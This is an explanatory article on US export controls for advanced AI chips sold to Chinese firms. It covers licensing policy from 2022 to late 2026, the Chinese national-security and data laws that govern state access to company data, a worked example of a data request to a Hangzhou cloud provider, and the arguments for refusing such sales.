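# Chinese State Access to Company Data and the Security Risk of Selling Advanced AI Chips to Chinese Firms

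## AI chips, export licences and US policy since 2022

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China, mainly on the grounds that they would strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Most of the companies that want the chips are commercial and run shops, search engines, messaging services and video apps. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work "in accordance with law". Some American officials, lawmakers and companies conclude that the Chinese military could get access to an advanced chip held by any Chinese firm. Others think this conclusion goes further than the law does, or that refusing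 to sell the chips harms the United States more than selling them.

### What the chips do and who buys them

Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the AI chip market, designs graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI requires the same kind of computation. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer multiplies by other numbers that represent text, a photograph or a radar signal.

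Training sets a model's parameters. To train a language model, chips run text through it, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly. They repeat this over trillions of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H200, the most capable chip that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell to China, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one H200 would take about 475 years to train the model, while ten thousand with fast links between them would take about two and a half weeks.

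Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per use than training. The parameters no longer change, and each new token takes about two operations per parameter, so a single server with eight H200s can hold and run the model in this example. Inference requires many chips only when millions of people use the model. A military staff that wanted to run an existing model for its own officers would need far fewer chips than a company training a new one.

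The same server can rank shopping results one day and sort satellite images the next, which is why officials call AI chips dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted the chips, lists what American officials believed China's military was doing with advanced computing, including faster decision-making, planning and logistics, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and calculations for the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Simulations of weapons physics usually need more precise arithmetic than AI does, and an H200 performs that arithmetic much more slowly than it performs AI arithmetic. But a civilian data centre has the right equipment for the AI uses on the list.

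Five Chinese companies matter most as users of advanced AI chips. Alibaba is an online retailer with a very large cloud-computing business, and it makes the Qwen family of AI models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, ByteDance owns TikTok, and Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. DeepSeek is a much smaller start-up known for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that Washington has approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It is less clear how DeepSeek gets its chips. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the technology outlet The Information that DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips that had been dismantled overseas and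 brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time.

All of these companies except DeepSeek also rent computing to others on a large scale. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached nearly 61 billion yuan (about US$9 billion) from July to September 2026, up 53% from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. So any of Alibaba's customers may use a chip that Nvidia sells to Alibaba, and Nvidia does not ordinarily see who those customers are.

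### How an export licence works

An export licence permits a named seller to send a stated quantity of a stated product to a named buyer. The exporter applies to BIS, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application, and BIS then approves it, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. The decision depends largely on the standard of review that BIS has announced beforehand. An applicant should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case" review, in which officials weigh each application. After the sale, a Chinese company also needs permission to pass a controlled chip to another organisation inside China.

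BIS can require a licence because of the product, the recipient or the intended use. Product-based controls, called item controls, cover a product and a destination. Since October 2022, chips above a certain performance threshold have needed a licence for export to China, whether the buyer is a missile institute or a hospital.

An end-user control covers particular organisations. The main one is the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled American technology without a licence. In 2015, for example, BIS listed four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities. For most of its history the list covered only the organisations it named. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but after trade negotiations with China it suspended the extension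 until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

End-use controls restrict exports for particular purposes, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, whoever the buyer is. In May 2025 BIS advised companies that training an AI model for a firm headquartered in China is a "red flag" for both purposes, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag obliges the exporter to find out more before going ahead, but it does not ban the transaction.

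Controls on users and uses work only if someone knows who the user is and what the use will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in 2022 that military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and resources between civilian and military use, weakens these controls by making it harder to tell which items are for restricted purposes. BIS was writing about Americans who help Chinese factories make chips, but the same reasoning applies to the chips themselves. An item control with a presumption of denial avoids this problem because the exporter and the government hardly need to ask about the buyer, but they have to ask again once BIS relaxes the control.

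### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Its stated aim was to keep the chips from being used to modernise China's military, including its nuclear weapons programme, or to surveil Chinese citizens. The limit was based on both a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon released versions for China with slower links.

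BIS ended that workaround with a second rule, issued on 17 October 2023. The rule dropped link speed as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The density limit addressed another possible workaround, combining many smaller chips in place of one restricted chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

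The 2023 rule also introduced total processing performance (TPP), the measure American export rules have used since. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers because it performs twice as many operations per second on them.

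The Bureau of Industry and Security's second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also applied to Chinese companies abroad. It set a presumption of denial for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were being sent to a third country. The bureau also put more weight on AI itself than it had a year before. It wrote that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted such models in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily.

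Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 2,400, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds.

The H200 decision went much further, since that chip has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December, the date given by the legal-news site JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The United States would take 25% of the proceeds, which Trump described as a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

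The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include adequate supply for American customers and screening of the Chinese buyer's customers. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

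Sales then ran well below what Washington was willing to allow, in large part because the Chinese government restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World. The cluster in the training example above is also about that size.

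In the same month Nvidia lost its chief executive for eleven days. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and had led it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November. News organisations had reported that he had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. They also reported that US intelligence officials suspected China's Ministry of State Security of having recruited her to gather information about Nvidia and perhaps to influence its position on chip sales to China.

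There is no public evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation or that Nvidia's secrets leaked, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*, and Beijing rejects the allegation. On the day of the resignation, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about Alice Huang. American officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to CNN reporting summarised in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026).

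Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. It had received input from senior US officials and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but urged the company to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). That internal investigation continues.

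The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened policy on 16 November with a rule on remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in South-East Asia, and for years this appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

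Under the new rule, companies need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese firms access to more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. BIS scheduled it to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). CNA reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays in training the company's next models, and that the Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

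A day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Some observers attribute it to a harder line on China after Huang's departure, but Beijing's import restrictions could explain it equally well.

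Since Huang's return, Nvidia has presented itself as a partner in enforcement. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its software to verify where the chips are. It also said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on the types and quantities of chips that may go to countries of concern, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips and blamed a complicated supply chain, The Standard reported.

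The argument about Chinese law concerns licensed sales rather than smuggling. For example, a company such as Alibaba might buy chips under licence and install them in its own data centre, and it may have no wish to work for the PLA. A buyer in any country might resell a chip, have it stolen, or rent it to a customer who lies about his identity, so the question is how much risk is added when the buyer is subject to Chinese law.

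## What Chinese law says about handing data to the state

Six Chinese statutes govern most of what a company must do when the state asks it for information. The National Security Law of 2015 and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 place broad duties of support on everyone. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law of 2021 have narrower articles on network companies and data. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, and the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 give investigators extra powers in spying and terrorism cases.

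Two kinds of agency recur in these laws. "Public security organs" are the police. "State security organs" (also translated as national security bodies, agencies or authorities) are the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and its provincial and city offices. Only some of the laws mention military agencies, which matters because the American concern is mainly about the PLA.

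### General duties to support security and intelligence work

Article 11 of the National Security Law makes safeguarding national security a duty of every citizen, enterprise and social organisation. Article 2 defines national security broadly, to include the welfare of the people and the sustained development of the economy. Under Article 77, organisations must report leads on harmful acts and truthfully provide any evidence of such acts that they know of. They must also give "necessary support and assistance" to state security organs, the police and "relevant military bodies", according to the translation hosted by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy (*National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2015).

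The law provides very few means of enforcing the duty, however. It contains no procedure for making a request and no fine for refusing one, and Article 13 leaves the punishment of anyone who neglects the duty to other laws. Some articles protect those who help. Article 81 provides compensation for property damaged in the process, and Article 82 lets organisations complain about unlawful conduct by officials. Under Article 83, exceptional measures that restrict citizens' rights must follow the law and go no further than security requires.

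Article 52 requires all state bodies to promptly report any national security information they obtain during their ordinary duties. An internet regulator that found such information while inspecting a company would therefore have to pass it up the hierarchy, even if it had asked for the material for another reason.

The National Intelligence Law is more specific about who can ask for help. The legislature adopted it in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. The 2018 version appears to be current. China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018) lists it as valid, and *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation that Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO, updated in March 2026, still follows it.

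The law empowers military intelligence agencies. Article 5 of the amended Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2018), groups the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and the intelligence agencies of the armed forces as "national intelligence work institutions". They must cooperate with one another, and other state bodies must cooperate with them. Under Article 3, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, leads and organises military intelligence work. Military agencies therefore hold any power that later articles give to "intelligence institutions".

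Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to guard any of its secrets that they learn. American officials cite the duty to support intelligence work most often. The article also promises state protection to those who help. Article 8 requires intelligence work itself to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Lawyers disagree about how far "in accordance with law" limits the duty in Article 7.

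Article 14 builds on the general duty by allowing intelligence institutions carrying out lawful work to call on organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the source of this translation, renders the verb *yaoqiu* as "request". Other English versions use "require", and the Chinese verb can mean either. The article does not list what counts as support or specify what form a request must take.

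Article 16 is more concrete and closer to the usual meaning of access to data. Intelligence officers who have approval and show their credentials may enter restricted places, question organisations and individuals, and read or take relevant files, materials and items. Covert surveillance falls under Article 15, which requires "strict approval procedures" but does not describe them. Article 17 covers the use and requisition of vehicles, communication equipment and premises.

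Article 11 of the law directs intelligence agencies to collect information about acts that endanger China's national security and interests, if foreigners commit, direct or fund those acts or people in China collude with foreigners to commit them. A customer list with no foreign connection would not obviously fit. But Article 2 gives intelligence work a broader purpose, which includes informing major national decisions, and Article 14 does not repeat Article 11's requirement of a foreign connection.

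Article 28 sets the penalties for obstructing intelligence work. The intelligence institution can recommend that an offender's employer discipline him, or the police or state security organs can issue a warning or detain him for up to 15 days. Article 28 does not mention declining a request under Article 14. Article 29 provides the same penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Neither article includes a fine, and neither allows military intelligence agencies to detain anyone themselves.

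More serious cases can go to the criminal courts. Under Article 277 of China's Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing the police or state security organs in a national security task is punishable by up to three years in prison if it has serious consequences, even without violence or threats.

Article 19 also forbids officials to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do. Under Article 27, anyone may report or accuse an intelligence agency that breaks the law, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result. The law does not provide for court review of a request before a company complies.

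### Rules on networks and data

The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which include the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them. Cloud companies are clearly covered. Operators' main duty to the security agencies, under Article 30, is to give the police and state security organs "technical support and assistance" when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The quoted wording is from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Older commentary cites this provision as Article 28, its number until the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

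The law does not define "technical support". Helping investigators read a database or trace an account seems to fit the phrase, but Article 30 does not explicitly mention handing over data. It also does not mention the military, and Article 80 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission.

A company that refuses faces an administrative penalty under Article 70 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The authorities first order the company to comply. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about US$7,400 to US$74,000) and fine the responsible staff between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. CSET's translation omits this article, so it numbers several later articles differently.

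Other provisions restrict what agencies do with information. Under Article 32, cyberspace regulators and other departments may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. Article 47 requires officials who supervise cybersecurity to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential. As written, Article 32 is a fairly strong limit, but it covers only information that departments obtain in their cybersecurity role, and espionage investigations are a separate function with their own rules.

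The 2025 amendment widened the law's reach abroad. The old text made foreigners liable for attacks with severe consequences on China's critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications systems. The new text covers any conduct overseas that harms China's cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress (2026). In serious cases, the Ministry of Public Security can freeze the offender's assets. This provision lets the state punish conduct, but it does not let the state demand the contents of a server in another country.

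The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the closest thing in Chinese law to an ordinary rule on government requests for data. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, a definition broad enough to include the parameters of an AI model. Article 35 allows the police and state security organs to obtain data when needed to protect national security or investigate crimes. They must follow "strict approval procedures", in the wording of DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), and organisations and individuals must cooperate with them.

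The approval step is hard to evaluate from the statute alone. Article 35 refers to "relevant State provisions" for the procedure. It does not specify who must approve a request, how senior that person must be or what evidence they need to see, and it does not require a judge's approval. The English text on the website of China's public prosecutors, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021), uses "strict approval formalities" instead of "procedures" but is no more specific.

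Article 48 sets the penalties for refusing to cooperate. The authorities order the company to comply, warn it and fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. They may also fine responsible staff between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The Cybersecurity Law sets the same amounts, but under Article 48 the authorities impose the fine with the order, without waiting for the company to keep refusing. Refusal does not put the company's business licence at risk under this article.

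Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. It would apply, for example, if an American prosecutor asked Alibaba for records held in Hangzhou. Some English-language commentary mistakenly cites the article as the source of the Chinese state's own access to company data.

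Breaching Article 36 carries heavier penalties than refusing a Chinese security agency under Article 35. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for a refusal, and can suspend its operations or revoke its licence.

Article 38 covers data that state bodies collect for their own work. These bodies must stay within their legal duties, follow the procedures in other laws, and keep personal information and commercial secrets confidential. They may not provide the data to others illegally, but this does not rule out transfers between agencies that another law permits. Like the Cybersecurity Law, this law lets the police and state security organs request data but does not name the armed forces among those who can. Article 54 leaves rules on protecting military data to the Central Military Commission.

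### Espionage and terrorism investigations

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, broadened the definition of espionage beyond its earlier focus on state secrets and intelligence. The definition now includes stealing or illegally providing other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests. Under Article 6, state security organs lead counter-espionage work, and the police and relevant military departments cooperate with them.

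Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law explicitly allows state security officers on a counter-espionage task to consult and collect relevant documents, data, materials and items, and requires the organisations that hold them to cooperate. The head of a state security organ at the level of a city with districts, or higher, must approve, and officers may not go beyond the scope that the task requires. The article is clearer than the Data Security Law about who approves a request, though the approver belongs to the same organisation as the officers asking.

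Article 41 also requires telecommunications and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" to espionage investigations. A company that refuses to hand over data faces the penalties in the Data Security Law, under Article 59. Under Article 60, individuals who deliberately obstruct can receive a warning or up to 10 days' detention, along with a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, and can be prosecuted if the act is a crime.

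Article 8 requires organisations and citizens to keep the secrets of counter-espionage work. Article 11 allows state security organs to use the information they gather on people and organisations only for counter-espionage, but Article 70 lets them apply the law's provisions to other threats to national security.

The Counter-Terrorism Law imposes the most specific technical duty of the six statutes. Article 18 requires telecommunications companies and internet service providers to give the police and state security organs technical interfaces (connections through which the agency can reach a system), decryption and other support to prevent and investigate terrorism. Article 51 also allows the police to collect information and materials from any organisation when they investigate a suspected terrorist act.

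The penalties under this law are the heaviest for companies. Article 84 fines a telecommunications or internet company between 200,000 and 500,000 yuan if it fails to provide the required interfaces or decryption. In serious cases, the fine is more than 500,000 yuan, with no stated maximum, and responsible staff can be fined up to 500,000 yuan and detained for 5 to 15 days.

| Law | Who may ask | For what | Procedure | Penalty for refusal | Secrecy | Data held abroad |
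|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | State security organs, police, "relevant military bodies" (Art. 77) | Evidence of harmful acts; necessary support and assistance | None in the text | No amount; Art. 13 refers to other laws | Organisations must keep state secrets (Art. 77) | No rule |
| National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | State security organs, police intelligence, military intelligence (Art. 5) | Support and cooperation (Arts 7, 14); files, materials and items (Art. 16) | Approval and credentials under Art. 16; no steps in Art. 14 | For obstruction: workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution for a crime (Art. 28) | Duty to guard intelligence secrets (Art. 7); up to 15 days' detention for leaks (Art. 29) | Agencies may work at home and abroad (Art. 10); no separate rule on data |
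| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Police, state security organs (Art. 30) | Technical support and assistance from network operators | No steps in Art. 30 | Order to comply, then 50,000–500,000 yuan; staff 10,000–100,000 (Art. 70) | No gag on the company in Art. 30; duty of confidentiality on officials (Art. 47) | Covers networks in mainland China (Art. 2); liability for harmful conduct abroad (Art. 77) |
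| Data Security Law (2021) | Police, state security organs (Art. 35) | Data for national security or criminal investigations | "Strict approval procedures" under other state rules | Order to comply and 50,000–500,000 yuan; staff 10,000–100,000 (Art. 48) | No gag in Art. 35; secrecy law applies to state secrets (Art. 53) | Art. 35 has no rule on location; liability for harmful data handling abroad (Art. 2) |
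| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | State security organs (Art. 26) | Documents, data, materials and items | Approval by the head of a city-level or higher organ | Data Security Law fines (Art. 59); up to 10 days' detention for obstruction (Art. 60) | Duty to keep counter-espionage secrets (Art. 8) | No rule on location in Art. 26 |
| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015, amended 2018) | Police, state security organs (Art. 18); police (Art. 51) | Interfaces and decryption; information and materials | No approval step in Arts 18 or 51 | Interfaces and decryption: 200,000–500,000 yuan, more in serious cases; staff fines and detention (Art. 84) | Agencies and companies must keep state and commercial secrets and personal privacy (Art. 48) | No rule on location in Arts 18 or 51 |

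In the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, references to data or networks inside the country mean mainland China, so a server in Hong Kong counts as abroad, according to CSET's translation.

### A worked request for a customer's records

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou rents servers to a small trading firm. The city's state security bureau suspects that the trading firm is sending plans of power stations to a foreign government. The bureau wants to know who used the account, where they logged in from and what files they stored.

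The bureau has several possible legal bases. Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law fits best because the bureau suspects espionage. Article 35 of the Data Security Law would also apply, since the data concern national security. So would Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law, because a foreign government may be directing the firm, which is the kind of conduct described in Article 11 of that law. If the bureau uses Article 26, its own head can approve the request, since Hangzhou is a city with districts. None of these articles requires the bureau to go to a court first.

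Officers then bring the request to the company, and this is its best chance to object. It can check their credentials, ask whether an official of the right rank has approved the request, and ask which records the investigation needs. If the officers wanted the records of every customer in the city, the company could cite the limit in Article 26 and ask them to narrow the request. It would have weaker grounds for objecting under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, where the only comparable limit is the word "necessary".

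The company probably has much of what the bureau wants. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires it to verify customers' real identities for certain services, including network access and domain registration. If the company operates critical information infrastructure, Article 39 also requires it to store personal information and important data from its Chinese operations inside mainland China.

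Customer privacy would be a weak ground for refusing to hand over data. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids a network operator to give personal information to others without consent, but Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy statute of 2021, lets a company handle personal information without consent when a legal duty requires it. Commercial secrecy is not a much stronger ground, because the laws deal with it by requiring officials to keep the material confidential.

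If the customer has encrypted its files, the company would still have to help where it can, because Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires technical support. For instance, it would have to supply copies of the files or keys that it holds. If only the customer has the key, the company can reply that it cannot decrypt the files. Article 18 of the Counter-Terrorism Law explicitly requires help with decryption in terrorism cases, but it does not specify what happens when a provider has no key.

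Some of the files may be on the company's servers in Singapore. Article 35 of the Data Security Law neither limits requests to data stored in China nor expressly extends them to data stored elsewhere. The company could argue that Singaporean law forbids the transfer, but none of the Chinese articles on access contains an exception for conflicts with foreign law. The company might therefore have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

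If the company refuses outright, Article 59 of the Counter-Espionage Law subjects it to the fine in Article 48 of the Data Security Law, which is at most 500,000 yuan. That is very little for a large company. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business took in about that much every minute in July–September 2026. The people who made the decision risk more, because the bureau could treat their refusal as deliberate obstruction and detain them for up to 10 days. In a serious case, prosecutors could charge them under the Criminal Law.

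The company can contest a penalty afterwards. Article 68 of the Counter-Espionage Law gives it 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, a review by a government body, and then 15 days to sue if it loses. It can also report the officers for exceeding their powers. These routes are narrower if the bureau has opened a criminal case. Under a 2018 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, the company cannot bring an administrative lawsuit over acts that the police and state security organs carry out under express authority in the Criminal Procedure Law. The access provisions do not suspend the duty to cooperate while a complaint is pending.

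The customer may never find out that the company gave its data to the state. Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires the company to keep the secrets of counter-espionage work. Where another law requires secrecy, Article 18 of the Personal Information Protection Law lifts the usual duty to notify people. An employee who tipped off the customer would risk detention.

A military intelligence officer making the same request could not use Article 35 of the Data Security Law or Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law, and a refusal would not bring the fines attached to them. He would have to rely on the National Intelligence Law, supported by the general duty in the National Security Law, and would need the police or a state security organ to detain anyone who obstructed him. He might find it easier to ask the state security bureau for a copy, since Article 5 of the National Intelligence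 Law requires the two agencies to cooperate. But if the bureau had collected the records under the Counter-Espionage Law, Article 11 of that law would allow their use only for counter-espionage.

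## The case for refusing sales to Chinese firms

The argument for refusing chip sales to Chinese firms does not rest on any single statute. It combines the laws with the weakness of Chinese courts, the policy of military-civil fusion and the usefulness of the chips. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A Chinese firm is subject to Chinese law wherever it operates.
2. The Chinese state can demand the firm's help in secret, and no independent court will stop it.
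3. Military-civil fusion directs civilian technology to the PLA.
4. Advanced chips increase what the state can make the firm provide.
5. A sale to the firm therefore puts the chips within the military's reach.

The Data Security Law leaves open whether Chinese law follows a firm abroad, but in practice the state can put pressure on a foreign subsidiary through its Chinese parent company. The parent of a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, can usually choose the subsidiary's managers, and the parent's executives live in China, where the police can detain them. The state can use this pressure without claiming any authority over Singapore.

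In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), the trade and data policy consultant Nigel Cory told the commission, which advises Congress, that China has no independent judiciary that can restrain the state's access to company data and no rule requiring anyone to disclose when access happens. American cloud companies publish reports on the government requests they receive, but none of the major Chinese platforms in South-East Asia does. Cory concluded that the means of compulsion are "always on", whether or not the state is using them.

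Cory conceded that Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate may be right to doubt that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law was meant to make companies actively gather information, but he argued that the exact limits of the duty matter little if no court will enforce them. He also acknowledged that public evidence is not enough to establish whether Beijing deliberately uses Chinese companies to collect foreign data. He made the common mistake of citing Article 36 of the Data Security Law for the Chinese state's own access to data, but his argument still holds because Article 35 provides for that access.

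The claim about chips depends on what China can make for itself. If Alibaba could buy equally good Chinese chips in the same quantity, American ones would add nothing to what the state could demand of it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department that officials should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese buyers could get at home in useful quantities, rather than with better chips on sale in America (House Select Committee on China, 2025). By that test, he thought the H20 would substantially help Chinese AI. The H200 is several times faster, so by the same test it would help more, as long as Chinese factories have not caught up.

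Chinese law refers to data, files, technical assistance and "support", but the access provisions do not mention computing time. The argument therefore holds only if the state could use the general duty of support to gain use of a company's machines, or could get the same benefit by taking the models produced on them.

### Arming the military or running an undetectable risk

Opponents of sales draw two conclusions from these premises. The stronger is that selling advanced chips to a Chinese firm amounts to arming the PLA. The weaker is that the risk is unacceptable because nobody outside China could detect military use of the chips.

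Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, comes close to the strong conclusion. He opened his January 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with a comparison to arms sales (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, 2026). He said that selling H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). He also told lawmakers that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to keep civilian and military computing apart, according to the news report *US Lawmakers*.

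This conclusion depends on every premise in the list. The premise about fusion must establish that the PLA actually benefits from what companies such as Alibaba do with their chips, because a power that the state never used would not help the PLA. The PLA could benefit without using the chips itself. If Alibaba trained a model for its shoppers and the PLA then adopted it, the sale would have helped the PLA even though an inspector at the data centre would have found only civilian work.

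The weaker conclusion does not require military-civil fusion to work well. It requires the premise about secret demands, and chips useful enough that some military body might want them. It also requires two unlisted premises. The first is that no licence condition or monitoring system could reveal misuse. The second is that the possible harm outweighs whatever the United States gains from the sale, and that judgement cannot be settled by interpreting Chinese law.

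Military use of a company's chips could plausibly go undetected. If a company with 10,000 H200s lent a military office one eight-chip server, enough to run a large model, it would give up only 0.08% of its chips, which would be easy to miss in the normal variation of a cloud business. Training a large model would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so more employees would notice, but none of them would have to tell the American government.

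Different evidence would weaken each conclusion. If most Chinese companies turned out to refuse military work, the strong conclusion would lose much of its force, but an outsider still could not tell which companies had agreed to it. A reliable monitor on every chip would remove the worry about hidden use, but the PLA could still adopt models that a company had trained openly for civilian purposes.

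Moolenaar's proposals fit the weaker conclusion better. In January 2026 he wrote to the Commerce Department about documents showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. According to his letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, DeepSeek's models had since entered PLA systems. He asked the department to rigorously enforce the certification against military use required by its H200 rule, even if that stopped the exports altogether, but he did not ask it to scrap the rule. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* describes his 2025 proposal to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. A cap leaves room for some sales, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every sale is an arms delivery.

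Other positions are harder to classify. The cybersecurity entrepreneur Alperovitch told the same House committee that the government should grant no licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Yet he also called the AI Overwatch Act a sound framework. That bill would require notice to Congress and verifiable safeguards against military use before an export went ahead, which implies that some exports might be acceptable.

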